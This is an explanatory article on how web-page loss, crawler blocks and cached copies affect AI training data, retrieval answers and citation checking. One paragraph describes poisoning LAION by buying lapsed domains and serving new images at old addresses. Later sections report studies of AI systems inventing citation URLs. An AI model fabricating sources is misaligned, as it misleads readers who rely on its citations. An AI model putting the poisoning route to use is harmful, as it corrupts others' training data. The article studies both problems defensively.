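An investigator can check one website by comparing the addresses in Common Crawl's index with the site's sitemap, a file in which some owners list all their pages. Common Crawl warns that not all sitemaps are accurate. It also warns that its latest crawl alone doesn't include everything it holds, so the comparison should cover several years of crawls.

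### Blocks on training crawlers

Crawler blocks are easier to measure than dead pages because most appear in public robots.txt files. The two most important crawler names here are CCBot, which Common Crawl uses, and GPTBot, which collects training text for OpenAI.

*Consent in Crisis* (2024) set the baseline, finding that in less than a year, robots.txt rules had restricted about 5% of the tokens (the word fragments that models process) in C4 and other major training corpora. The best known successor is *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025). Lawenda's November 2026 study covers ordinary websites, most of which earlier studies had left out.

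| Sites checked | What counted as a block | Share blocking | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The 2,000 domains with the most text in three training corpora | Restrictive robots.txt rules | 26.5% | *Consent in Crisis*, as Lawenda reports it |
| A random sample of domains in the same corpora | Restrictive robots.txt rules | 3.4% | *Consent in Crisis*, as Lawenda reports it |
| The million most visited sites | A rule against CCBot | 9.5% | *Web Crawler Restrictions* |
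| 3,668 news outlets | A rule against GPTBot | 34.2% | *Web Crawler Restrictions* |
| 3.4 million sites in five European countries | Any opt-out from AI training | 0.7% to 3.8%, by country | Lawenda |

Most websites don't block training crawlers, but the sites that supply the most text often do, so the share of sites that block is a poor guide to the share of text that a new crawl would lose. The 2025 study found that over 20% of the pre-2024 tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational text filtered from Common Crawl, came from domains that now block CCBot.

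Blocks also change the mix of sources that remain. Among the news outlets, 55.4% of those that raters judged highly factual blocked OpenAI's crawlers, compared with 3.7% of those with low ratings. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found, according to Lawenda's summary, that 60.0% of reputable news sites disallowed at least one AI crawler in their robots.txt files, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. A developer who obeys these rules and makes no other adjustment will collect relatively more text from unreliable sites.

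Many blocks are set by a hosting platform rather than chosen by the site's owner. Lawenda matched each robots.txt file against the templates of companies that host websites. In the Czech Republic 78% of opt-outs came from a platform's default setting, as did 71% in Slovakia, mostly because a dominant online shop platform had written the rule for its customers. In Poland, Hungary and Germany, files written for one site were the largest group. A change in one company's template could therefore open or close thousands of sites to crawlers at once.

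Researchers who look for blocks in Common Crawl's own lists will miss some, because a site that has always blocked CCBot is unlikely to be listed. In Lawenda's random Slovak sample, such lists missed about a third of the opt-outs.

It is harder to show how much text the blocks have removed. *Infini-News* (2026), which describes a searchable collection of 1.3 billion articles from Common Crawl's news crawl, reports a noticeable drop in articles per month from about mid-2023. Many publishers added rules against CCBot around that time, after OpenAI announced GPTBot in August and Google announced a similar control in September. The timing is consistent with blocking as a cause, but nobody compared individual publishers' article counts before and after they blocked the crawler, so other changes to the crawl could explain part of the drop.

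Facts that appear on few websites are the most at risk of being lost. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a test of short factual questions, removed every question whose reference pages belonged to publishers that used the opt-out controls of Google, OpenAI or Anthropic. This cut the test from 2,664 questions to 1,855, a 30.4% reduction. Some of those facts surely appear on other sites too, so that figure is an upper limit on the share of answers that the opt-outs put out of reach.

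### Removing text after the crawl

A new block doesn't affect text that a crawler has already collected, so publishers have asked Common Crawl to delete their articles, with limited success. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Skrenta (2025), the organisation's executive director, explains that it can't edit its files after publication without breaking their integrity. Instead, it leaves the articles' addresses out of later crawls and hides them in its public search tools. He adds that a "no captures" search result reflects how the index works, not what the files hold.

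If a newspaper has asked Common Crawl to remove its articles, an empty result in Common Crawl's index is almost no evidence that those articles were missing from a model's training text.

Publishers are not satisfied with Common Crawl's removals. *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that in November 2025 *The Atlantic* still found articles by *The New York Times* and Danish publishers in the archive, although Common Crawl had agreed to remove them. The *Times* had made its request in July 2023. According to PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims*, the archive's content files showed no changes since 2016. The News Media Alliance, an American trade body, wrote in its *Letter to Common Crawl* (2026) that some members had sent requests more than two and a half years earlier without success. Another trade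 body sent a cease and desist letter in June 2026. Skrenta denies misleading anyone and says that nobody at Common Crawl ever called the removal process instantaneous or complete.

In practice, whether old text reaches a model depends mainly on the developer. Common Crawl publishes a list of the legal requests it has received so that developers can filter the text themselves. *Apertus* (2025) describes an openly documented language model whose developers checked which sites now block popular AI crawlers and deleted those sites' text from every earlier crawl, including crawls from years when the sites had no such rule. English lost more than the other languages. Under this policy, a page that was open to crawlers and captured in 2019 can be missing from the training data of a model trained in 2025 because its owner added a blocking rule in 2024.

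Two models trained on the same Common Crawl files can have very different gaps if their developers filtered the files differently. Someone who wants to know why a model lacks a page needs the date of the crawl and the date and rules of the filter.

### Datasets that store only addresses

Image datasets often contain only the web addresses of images, along with labels or captions. Incidents1M, a collection of disaster photographs, releases only labels and addresses because of copyright and the cost of distributing the files. The best known example, LAION-5B, consists of 5.8 billion pairs of an image's address and its caption (*LAION-5B*, 2022). Every user has to download the images, so two teams that start from the same list in different years end up with different training data.

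*Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023) tested methods for telling whether an image generator had trained on a given picture, and about 10% of the LAION links in its experiments were dead. The researchers also couldn't be certain that every image they downloaded was the one the generator had trained on, since an owner may have replaced a picture without changing its address. The dead share is almost certainly higher today. If a tenth of the remaining links had failed each year since, about a third of the original links would now be dead.

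Newer projects report their downloads in more detail, but their figures are easy to misread. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) reports the results of downloading images from DataComp, another list of addresses. When the count was made, the program had processed 372 million of 941 million addresses. That 39.5% is its progress through the list, not the share of images that survived. The study defines download survival as the share of attempted addresses that returned a file. Usable survival also requires that the file opens and passes quality checks, and the most common reason for rejecting a downloaded file was that the image was too small. Only download survival is much use for measuring decay, and even then some of the failures are refusals.

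A project can also hide decay by accident. *Theia* (2026) describes a program that collected exactly 100,000 images from Incidents1M. Whenever a download failed for good, it took the next address from the 1.7 million still available. This is a sensible way to get a complete training set, but the finished set contains only images that could still be downloaded. If images from small local news sites disappear sooner than images from large photo services, more of the replacements will come from the large services, and the final count of 100,000 will not show this.

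Changed images are a worse problem than missing ones. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) warns that link rot makes LAION impossible to reproduce fully and also allows data poisoning, the planting of harmful examples in a model's training data. An attacker could buy a lapsed domain that LAION links to and put new pictures at the old addresses. Anyone who downloaded the dataset afterwards would train on the attacker's images with the original captions.

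To prevent this, the makers of a dataset can store each address with a hash, a code like the digests in the Wayback Machine's index. The user computes the hash of the downloaded file and discards the file if the two codes differ. An exact hash also rejects harmless changes, such as a site compressing its pictures again, so a strict check makes the dataset smaller. Some projects could instead use a perceptual hash, which stays similar when a picture looks much the same, but this is easier for an attacker to get past. Both kinds can only check a file that arrives, so neither can recover a missing image.

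Consent can also change after a crawl. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examined CommonPool, a dataset of image addresses taken from Common Crawl, and found 353,000 robots.txt files that name CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, so the researchers suggest that many owners added the CCBot rules after the crawl. Anyone who now downloads the images with a program that doesn't identify itself as CCBot may fetch them from sites that have since withdrawn permission.

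### What reaches the model

A page can be in the snapshot without the model learning what it says. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), Kandpal and colleagues counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer. Models answered correctly much more often when there were many. When the researchers deleted the relevant documents for some questions and retrained a model, it did worse on questions that had previously had many such documents. Larger models did better on rare facts, and today's models are much larger, so the exact numbers are out of date.

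The finding implies that the harm from losing a page depends on how many other pages repeat its facts. If the council's flood report was the only page that gave the figure of 650 homes, a model might well not have learned the figure even with the report in its training text. If forty newspaper stories repeated the figure, losing the report would do little harm. The greatest damage probably comes when the report and most of the stories disappear together, for instance because a local newspaper closes.

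Older versions of a page can also outweigh newer ones. Developers usually state a cutoff date, after which the model has no information. *Dated Data* (2024) proposes a way to find the effective cutoff for a source such as Wikipedia by testing which dated version a model matches best. For many of the models it tested, the effective cutoff differed from the stated one.

The study gives two reasons. Deduplication often misses copies with slightly different wording, so outdated versions of a page stay in the training text. New Common Crawl releases also contain a lot of material much older than their release dates. Adding the latest crawl therefore doesn't replace what the model learned from earlier ones. In the council's case, a model with a stated cutoff of 2024 could still answer 400, because copies of the 2019 text, and of stories based on it, outnumber copies of the revised report.

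These results come from models that are more than two years old, and developers may have improved their filters since. But developers still combine crawls from many years, so the mechanism remains. News text is easier to date. *Infini-News* found that monthly article counts by crawl date and by publication date usually differed by less than a million, so for news the crawl date is a fair guide to the date of the facts.

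No published experiment appears to isolate dead pages as a cause of missing knowledge. Kandpal and colleagues deleted every relevant document in their retraining test, but when a page dies, some pages that quoted it usually survive. The closest test on web data, *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025), compared models trained with and without text from sites that opt out of AI crawlers, and found that excluding this text caused little loss of general knowledge.

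One reason may be that blocked text often survives elsewhere. The study's search of the filtered data for long passages from blocked sites found, among others, part of a *New York Times* opinion piece quoted on unilad.co.uk. The unilad page is now unavailable too, so a later crawl would have found neither the article nor the quotation. Tests of general knowledge are also unlikely to detect the loss of a single council report, since most of their questions cover things that many pages mention.

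Nobody has measured how much of a model's missing knowledge is due to dead pages. Researchers could do so by taking pages that Common Crawl captured shortly before they died, training one model with them and another without them, and testing both on facts from those pages. For now, the evidence supports only the weaker conclusion that page loss reduces the number of documents that state a fact, and that models learn a fact less well when fewer documents state it.

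### Keeping a corpus auditable

Researchers can find out later what a model could have learned only if somebody keeps the training text itself. A list of addresses is not enough, which is why LAION can't be rebuilt. Common Crawl's policy of never editing its files frustrates publishers, but it lets researchers open the 2019 copy of a page that has since vanished.

The text needs a manifest, a list that describes every document in the corpus. A useful manifest would give each document's address, source crawl, capture date and text hash, and would record which filters the developer applied and why each rejected document failed. An investigator can then work out why a page is missing. If the address is missing from the crawl, the page was probably never captured. If the crawl contains it but the manifest marks it as rejected, the developer's filter removed it. The separate robots.txt and error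 files that come with each crawl can show whether a missing page was blocked or already dead at the time.

Manifests can also ease the conflict between auditing and removal. A developer who has to delete an article can keep its address, date and hash. Anyone who holds a copy of the article can then check whether it was in the corpus, even though the manifest doesn't contain its text.

When a model's training text is available, software can search it for wording that matches the model's output. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that highlights the parts of a model's answer that appear word for word in its training data and shows the documents they come from. It searches trillions of tokens within seconds by using a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. Sorting puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other, so the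 program can find them by repeatedly halving the range it searches. For a corpus of four trillion tokens, that takes about 42 steps.

OLMoTrace displays the stored text, so it works even if the original page has disappeared. A match doesn't prove that the model learned the phrase from that document, though, especially if the phrase is common. "400 homes" probably occurs on thousands of unrelated pages, while a whole sentence from the flood report would be much stronger evidence.

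The tool also misses text that the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. The tool did well on passages of 7 tokens, but on passages longer than 15 it fell between 30 and 45 points behind a method designed for such changes. Each new name breaks the match, and the remaining short pieces occur in many documents. Paraphrased prose probably causes similar problems.

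*DebugLM* (2026) trains the model itself to indicate which dataset an answer draws on. This can help with short or reworded answers, where searching for matching words often fails. In one of its tests, a standard keyword search never identified the right source. But the label is a prediction by the model, and it names a whole dataset, so it can't show which version of a page the model read.

All the search tools need the complete training data. The institute Ai2 can offer OLMoTrace for its OLMo models because it holds all of their training text. When a company keeps its training data secret, nobody else can run such a search on its models.

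## Keeping retrieved sources current when an AI system answers

Grounding an answer in retrieved text can make up for an old training snapshot, but that text may be old too, because many systems retrieve stored copies of pages instead of fetching them from the publisher's server.

### Where the text behind an answer comes from

A search index holds the text a crawler downloaded on its last visit, which may have been minutes or months ago. A cache holds pages the provider saved from earlier requests. A live fetch downloads the page from the publisher's server while the user waits. One answer often mixes these sources. For example, a system may find a page and read a short extract in the index, then open the full page from the cache or live.

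| Where the text comes from | If the page has changed | If the page has died | What the user may notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search index | The model reads the old text until the next crawl | The model reads the deleted text until the index drops the page | The link opens different text, or an error |
| Provider's cache | The model reads the old text until the cached copy expires | The model reads the deleted text until the copy expires | The same, usually for a shorter time |
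| Live fetch | The model reads the new text | The model gets an error, or the text of a soft 404 | The answer lacks that source, or rests on an error page |

When an AI system answers from a stored copy of a page, its answer can differ from the live page it links to, even at the moment it answers. For example, if a chatbot in late 2021 uses an indexed copy of the 2020 version of the flood report, it answers "400 homes" and links to a page that already gives 650.

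Live fetching avoids this error but reaches less of the web. About a fifth of the pages in Zhang's October 2026 test refused requests from a simple program, so a stored copy may be the only text a system can get. Live fetching also returns soft 404s, which the tool reports as successful retrievals, so the model may get the council's homepage instead of the report. The model could then fill in the number from its training and still cite the report's address.

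### Which systems read stored pages

Providers document how retrieval works in their developer APIs, but their own chat apps may work differently, and the details change often.

Google's Gemini models have a tool that reads web pages whose addresses the user puts in the prompt. According to Google Cloud's *URL context*, the tool first looks for the page in Google's index and fetches it live only if the index has no copy, for example because the page is very new. The same document warns that some of the information may be stale. Firebase's *URL context*, written for app developers who use another Google service, describes the same two steps but states that the tool "does not fetch live versions of web pages". This contradicts the Google Cloud document, though it is true whenever the index has a copy. A user who pastes in the address of the flood report to get the latest version may therefore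 get an old one.

The tool's response lists each address with a status, such as success or error, but the documented fields don't show whether the text came from the index or the live site. *Agent Ecosystem Testing*, a set of March 2026 trials with Gemini 2.5 Flash, looked for clues in the amount of text returned. Three runs of one test used 1,288, 1,291 and 1,570 tokens, and the tester suspected that the tool had switched between stored and live copies, though three runs are weak evidence for that. The trials give better evidence that an error status doesn't prove a page is dead, because the tool failed all three times on a valid public PDF.

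OpenAI's web search has live access by default. According to OpenAI's documentation, developers can turn this off to limit the search to cached or indexed pages, but an older preview version of the tool ignores the setting and behaves as if live access were on. Even with live access, the model may cite a page based on the search results without opening it. Developers can check the record of each search call, which lists the model's actions and, with reasoning models, distinguishes searches from opened pages.

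Anthropic's Claude models have a separate tool for reading whole pages. Anthropic's documentation page *Web fetch tool* warns that the tool caches pages and may not return the latest version. When the tool can't read a page, the API still returns status code 200, with the error in the body of the response. Developers who monitor only status codes will miss these failures, just as link checkers miss soft 404s.

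In July 2026 a writer at Classmethod, a Japanese company that resells Anthropic's services, described asking Claude for the limits on a new type of table in Slack. Claude linked to the right page but reported 101 rows and 10,000 characters. ChatGPT gave 201 rows and 20,000 characters, which matched Slack's official page. Claude repeated the old figures however often the writer changed the model and asked again. Classmethod's *The story about how Claude's Web Fetch tool doesn't necessarily return the latest information* (2026) calls the cache the most likely cause. Nobody confirmed this, but a cache would explain why several models gave the same wrong numbers with the correct link. Developers can bypass the cache with an API setting, but the writer found no such option in the chat app.

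The same model can also read different copies of a page depending on who hosts it. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud division, its Bedrock service, which rents out several companies' models, answers search and fetch requests from a stored snapshot of the web by default. If the snapshot lacks a page, the model may tell the user so or answer from what it has. A developer can request live access, but if the account lacks permission, the model uses the snapshot and reports that it could not reach the web. AWS's example uses OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so by default an OpenAI model may read stored pages through Amazon and live ones through OpenAI. On Microsoft's Azure, the search tool for OpenAI models runs on Bing. Someone investigating an outdated answer therefore needs to know the host and the settings as well as the model.

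### What a citation contains

Each provider attaches different information to a source, and most of it doesn't help to date the text.

| Tool | What the response gives for each source | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI web search | Address, title and position in the answer; on request, every address the model consulted | None documented |
| Claude web search | Address, title and the cited passage | When the site was last updated |
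| Claude web fetch | Address, title, the page's text and, if the developer turns citations on, the cited passage | When the tool retrieved the content |
| Gemini URL context | Address and retrieval status | None documented |
| Gemini search, older format | A link through Google, with the site's domain as the title | None documented |
| Gemini search, newer format | The publisher's address, with the site's domain as the title | None documented |

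The cited passage is the most useful of these for a later check because it shows what the model read, even after the page has changed. Anthropic's "last updated" date applies to the site, not the indexed copy, so a page updated last week may still come with last month's text. The fetch tool's retrieval time is closer to what a checker needs, but the documentation doesn't specify whether the time given for a cached page is that of the original download or the later request.

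### Links that expire after 30 days

Some of Google's citation links stop working even when the cited page is still online. Google Cloud's *Generate grounded answers with RAG* (retrieval-augmented generation) states that the link for each web source redirects to the publisher and that these links "remain accessible for up to 30 days" after the answer. The statement applies to one product, Agent Search, formerly called Vertex AI Search, and was still in the documentation in August 2026.

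The same limit may apply to links from the Gemini API, since those in the sample response in Firebase's *Grounding with Google Search* also go through a Vertex AI Search address. The document doesn't include this limit. The 30-day period it mentions is how long Google's monitoring logs keep a response by default, which is unrelated to the links. The newer Gemini format avoids the problem, at least in Google's September 2026 example, where the citations contain the publishers' own addresses and the documentation mentions no expiry.

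An expired redirect does more harm than an ordinary dead link because the reader is left with only a domain, such as "aljazeera.com", and has to guess which article the answer used. With the publisher's own URL, the reader could look up a dead page in the Wayback Machine. Anyone measuring link rot in AI answers should count expired redirects separately, because the provider's link has failed and the cited page may still be online.

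Developers could follow each redirect when the answer arrives and keep the final address, but Google's terms may not allow this. *Grounding with Google Searchの再整理*, by the developer Takaaki Kakei, quotes a version of the terms that lets customers store the text of grounded results "excluding Links", for limited purposes such as a user's chat history. In April 2026 Google Cloud expanded the rights to copy and store results, but only for the version of the product with a ready-made user interface. Developers who use the API should read the current terms before they store links. They can avoid the question by choosing a tool that returns publishers' addresses directly.

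### How often a stored copy is out of date

Crawling theory gives a simple estimate of how often an index holds old text. Suppose a page changes at random moments, on average L times a day, and the crawler returns every T days. The chance that the page has not changed t days after a crawl is e^(−Lt). Just after the crawl the copy is certainly current, and the chance then falls until the next visit. Averaging over the whole interval gives

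share of time the copy is current = (1 − e^(−LT)) / (LT)

Take a page that changes every 30 days on average, with a crawl every 30 days. Then LT = 1, and the copy is current for 1 − e^(−1) = 63% of the time, so it is out of date for 37%. With a weekly crawl, LT = 7/30 = 0.233, and the copy is out of date for 11% of the time. The same calculation for other pages gives:

| Average time between changes | Out of date, weekly crawl | Out of date, crawl every 30 days | Out of date, crawl every 90 days |
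| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 days | 37% | 77% | 92% |
| 30 days | 11% | 37% | 68% |
| 1 year | 1% | 4% | 11% |

When a page changes much less often than the crawler visits, the share of time the stored copy is out of date is close to LT/2, where L is the page's average rate of change and T is the time between crawls. Halving the time between crawls then roughly halves that share.

The formula assumes that changes come at random, at a constant rate, and that one change doesn't make another more likely. A council page that lists new charges every April doesn't fit these assumptions, and the timing of its crawls matters more than their frequency. A copy made on 2 April stays current for almost a year. News pages often change several times on the day of publication and then hardly at all, so if the crawler visits after the first day, the formula overestimates how long an index holds an outdated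 version.

L should also be the rate at which the cited fact changes. A page whose menu changes every month may contain the same number for ten years. If a developer estimates L from changes in the whole text, the estimate will be too high and the cited fact will look more out of date than it is.

The formula works for deletions too, with L as the rate at which pages disappear. If pages have a half-life of one year, L is 0.0019 a day, and with a crawl every 30 days, about 3% of the stored copies will be of pages that have disappeared since the last crawl. The true share may be higher, because an index may keep a page for a while after a failed crawl. Changes are therefore a bigger problem than deletions for most indexes, although deletions are easier to detect.

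Crawling more often helps only up to a point, since no crawler can visit every page every day. Cho and Garcia-Molina (2003), in *Effective Page Refresh Policies for Web Crawlers*, showed that visiting pages in proportion to how often they change gives a less current collection than visiting them all equally often. If a crawler splits eight visits a month evenly between a page that changes daily and one that changes monthly, its copies are current 13% and 88% of the time, an average of 51%. If it visits in proportion to change, the daily page gets nearly all the visits, and each copy is current only 25% of the time. The daily page changes too fast for the extra visits to help much, and losing those visits leaves the copy of the monthly page out of date most of the time.

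Pages change at different rates, which is a good argument for combining an index with live fetching. The index can serve pages that seldom change, and the system can fetch prices, timetables and software limits live. A developer who can't estimate how often a page changes could have the system fetch it live whenever the question is about the present.

### What models do with outdated documents

A model may retrieve an old version of a page together with a newer one, or only the old version. In the Slack case the model apparently had only the old one. Reasoning about the text would not have revealed the error, although a date on the copy might have raised suspicion.

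A model given both the old and current versions of a source can still be misled by the old one. Ouyang, Pan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *HoH*, a set of questions built from differences between successive versions of Wikipedia articles. Outdated passages lowered accuracy by distracting models from the correct ones, and sometimes led models to give a potentially harmful answer even when the current information was also available. Search methods also failed to separate old versions from new ones.

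Real search results also disagree for other reasons. In *DRAGged into Conflicts*, Cattan, Jacovi, Ram and colleagues (2025) had experts label why the documents retrieved for a question disagreed. The categories included outdated information, misinformation, differences of opinion and answers that merely complement each other. Each calls for a different response. For example, if one source is outdated, the answer should follow the newer one, but if the sources differ in opinion, it should report both views. Models often handled the conflicts badly. Instructing them to reason explicitly about a possible conflict made the answers considerably better, though still far from reliable.

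Dates on documents help, but they can mislead. Fang, Tao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, added artificial publication dates to passages and asked seven models to rank them by relevance. Passages with recent dates rose by as many as 95 places, although their text was the same. The effect was weaker in larger models but appeared in all seven. A website owner could exploit this by updating the date on a page without changing anything else. A crawl date supplied by the retrieval system is harder to manipulate, and it shows when the copy the model is reading was collected.

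All of these studies used models more than a year old, and newer models are probably better at resolving conflicts between versions they can see. But a better model doesn't help when the search returns only the old version. It is therefore safer to exclude superseded versions from the search results, unless the question is about the past, and to give the model the date of every remaining document.

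### Testing research agents on a web that changes

Research agents are systems that search and read many pages to answer one hard question. Developers compare them on sets of questions with known answers. If a page that holds part of an answer goes offline, the comparison becomes unfair because agents tested later face a harder question than agents tested earlier.

Page loss can lower test scores substantially because each question may depend on several pages. In Pew's data, 8% of pages from 2023 disappeared within about half a year. If a question needs three particular pages and each has an 8% chance of disappearing, the chance of losing at least one is 1 − 0.92³ = 22%. Fewer than 22% of such questions become impossible, because some of the lost facts will be available elsewhere. Even so, a difference of a few points between two agents tested six months apart means little. A test can also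 become easier, for instance when somebody publishes the questions with their answers, and changes to the search engine can raise or lower scores.

A frozen collection removes this problem by giving every agent the same stored pages. BrowseComp-Plus (Chen, Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) starts from BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 difficult questions that OpenAI released for testing on the live web. It keeps 830 of them, with human-verified supporting documents, and adds documents that look relevant but don't contain the answer. The collection has about 100,000 documents.

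Because the documents stay fixed, researchers can change one part of an agent at a time. OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly with BM25, a keyword search method. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a search model that matches meaning, it answered 70.1% correctly and used fewer searches. On the live web, changes in the pages could also have caused the difference.

RetroSearch is part of *Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, Evans, Gambee and colleagues, 2025), a set of 89 research tasks in eight categories. It serves agents from a large store of pages downloaded in advance. The researchers found that agents using these pages performed comparably to agents on the live web. This supports the use of frozen tests in general, because it suggests that an agent's score on stored pages is a fair guide to its score on the live web, at least at the time of the download.

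The costs are considerable:

- Somebody has to download and check the pages, and may not have the right to share them.
- An agent that searches in an unexpected direction finds nothing, although the live web might have had the answer.
- A collection of 100,000 documents is tiny compared with the web, so finding the right document may be easier or harder than in real use.
- The questions left out are not a random sample. A question whose evidence had already disappeared could hardly pass the check, so the remaining ones probably favour durable pages.
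- The collection ages. Later models may have learned the documents in training, and the test can't show whether an agent finds information that is current today.

A developer who wants to compare two agents should use a frozen collection. Testing how well an agent handles dead links, blocked pages and outdated copies requires the live web. In that case, the developer should test all the agents in the same week and record which pages failed. Old live-test scores are of little use as a baseline.

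### What to do when a source has died

A system may find that a source is no longer available when a live fetch fails or when it checks the links before showing the answer. A system that reads only stored pages needs the link check to find out. One failed request is not enough to show that a source is gone. If the server refuses the request, the system should keep the citation and mark the link as unchecked. If repeated requests return a 404 or 410, it can drop the source, replace it, or link to an archived capture and label it as such.

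Dropping dead sources is simplest, and it guarantees that every link in the answer works. It makes sense when other sources support the claim. If the dead page was the only source, the system should also drop the claim or state that its source is no longer available. Removing the link but keeping the claim is the worst choice, because the reader gets no evidence and no sign that anything is missing.

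Replacing the source gives the reader a working page, and it is the best choice when the same document has moved to a new address. Replacing it with a different document is riskier. An automatic replacement could cite the 2019 newspaper article, which gives 400, for the figure of 650, or change the answer to 400 to match the article. Before using a new source, the system has to find the exact claim in it and compare the dates. It should also prefer a source with its own evidence, since several live pages may have copied the dead one.

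A labelled capture preserves the original source's text, including details that nobody else repeated. It is the strongest choice for claims about the past and for documents that only one organisation published. It works poorly for opening hours, prices or current law, which may have changed since the capture. The owner may also have removed the page because it contained a mistake. The system should give the date of the capture, state that the original is offline, and avoid presenting the claim as current. It should also check that the capture contains the cited passage.

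A good answer in 2025 would say that the council's 2021 report estimated 650 homes at risk, that the council has since removed the report, and that an archived copy is available. This is longer than "650 homes", but it tells the reader how old the figure is and where to check it. If the system could read the report only in a provider's private cache, it should say so and give the copy's date if known. The reader can't inspect that copy, so it is weaker evidence than a public capture of the same text.

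## Telling a dead source from an invented one

When a chatbot links to a council's flood report and the reader gets a 404 error, the error doesn't show whether the address is stale or invented. A stale link once led to a real page, so the answer may rest on a document that somebody still has, but an invented link is not evidence for anything.

### Four checks in order

A checker can tell a dead source from an invented one by asking, in order, whether the link opens, whether the page ever existed, whether it contained the cited text at the time, and whether that text supports the claim. Someone who skips the third question may blame the model for a change that the page's owner made later.

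The first check needs a browser, because many sites block automated requests. *What Drives AI Citations* (2026) reports an attempt to download 39,059 pages that AI systems had cited. Only 63.2% returned usable web text. The sites' robots.txt rules barred access to 18.9%, and 7.3% returned a 403 error. A program that obeys such rules would therefore leave about a quarter of the links unchecked. A page that does open may still be a soft 404.

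If a page is missing, an archived capture containing the document's text proves that the document once existed. Without one, the checker has to rely on weaker or less accessible evidence.

| Evidence about a dead address | What it suggests |
| --- | --- |
| The address is in the search results that the AI system received | The page almost certainly existed |
| The server returns a 410 | The page probably existed, since owners use this code for permanent removals |
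| An older page on another site links to the address | The page probably existed |
| A search for the title finds the document at another address | The document is real, but it moved or the model got the address wrong |
| The site's other pages use a different address pattern | The model may have invented the address, or it may date from before a redesign |
| No archive has a capture | Weak evidence of invention for an obscure page, stronger for a prominent one |

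The third check uses captures from around the date of the answer and from the preceding months, since the system may have read an old copy in its search index. The last check is to read the cited passage and compare its numbers, dates and scope with the claim.

### Failed links in AI answers

In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked each tool for the headline, publisher, date and URL. According to CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, Grok 3 gave links that led to error pages for 154 of the 200 excerpts. The researchers used only excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article in the first three results, so link rot can explain very few of these errors, and most of the URLs must have been wrong from the start.

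Rao and colleagues used a larger collection of links but did not know in advance which pages had existed. Part of their data came from DRBench, a set of 100 research questions in English and Chinese with stored answers from 23 systems (a different test from the similarly named Deep Research Bench). They report 53,090 links from DRBench, but the ten systems in their results account for only 23,269, so the total appears to include systems they left out of the results.

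Their program requested each address and counted error replies other than 403, failed connections and timeouts as failures. It then looked up each failed address in the Wayback Machine and classed the link as stale if it found a capture from any date, or as hallucinated (invented) if it found none.

| System | Links | Failed | Failed, with a capture | Failed, no capture (classed as invented) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
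| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 4.8% | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 5.2% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 6.6% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 0.8% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 1.1% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 0% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o mini with search | 402 | 8.7% | 0% | 8.7% |
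| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 0% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 5.2% | 13.3% |

The study's headline claim, based on these figures, is that 3% to 13% of links in AI answers are invented and 5% to 18% don't open. Rao and colleagues also conclude that deep research agents, which search in many steps and write long reports, invent links more often than ordinary search models (10.7% against 4.8%). That comparison depends almost entirely on Gemini's agent, which supplied 73% of the links in the deep research group. OpenAI's agent invented links at a lower rate than six of the eight search models.

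In the second part of the study, three newer models answered questions from ExpertQA and produced 168,021 links, of which 8.2% failed. The failure rate was 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. By subject, the overall rate ranged from 5.4% for business to 11.4% for theology, and Claude's rate for medicine was 17.4%.

The program collected these links from the results of each model's search tool, not from the text of its answers, so they include pages that the model may never have cited. Because a model can hardly invent an address that a search engine returned, the ExpertQA figures are a better guide to how many dead or blocked pages search tools return than to how often models make links up.

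### What a missing capture proves

This method cannot distinguish a real page that no archive copied from an invented one. Rao and colleagues acknowledge this but still call their figures lower bounds on invention, mainly because they expect other errors to outweigh it. For example, they excluded HTTP 403 replies, some of which could hide dead pages. But their browser test of such replies found almost none, so this exclusion can have hidden very few inventions.

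The same browser test suggests that the rates are too high. Nearly all the pages that had returned a 429 still worked, as did about half of those where the connection had failed. The main study counted both as failures, except on Reddit. A working page with no archived copy could therefore be counted as invented because its server was busy.

A simple formula corrects for gaps in the archive. Let d be the share of a system's links that fail, s the share that fail but have a capture, and c the share of real dead pages that have a capture. Then

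stale share = s / c

invented share = d − s / c

The formula assumes that no invented address has a capture, which is nearly always true. Of every 1,000 links from Gemini's deep research agent, 185 failed, and 52 of those had captures. The Internet Archive checked Pew's addresses and found copies of 16 in every 26 dead pages. If the same share of the agent's dead pages had captures, the 52 captures would represent 52 × 26/16, or about 85 real pages. The other 100 or so failed links would be invented, which is about 10% of all the agent's links instead of the 13.3% that failed and had no capture.

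The next table applies the formula to five of the systems. The corrected rates are not in the study, and they depend heavily on the value of c. The reason for including 0.45 is given below.

| System | Classed as invented | Corrected, c = 0.9 | Corrected, c = 16/26 | Corrected, c = 0.45 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 13.3% | 12.7% | 10.1% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o with search | 8.8% | 8.8% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
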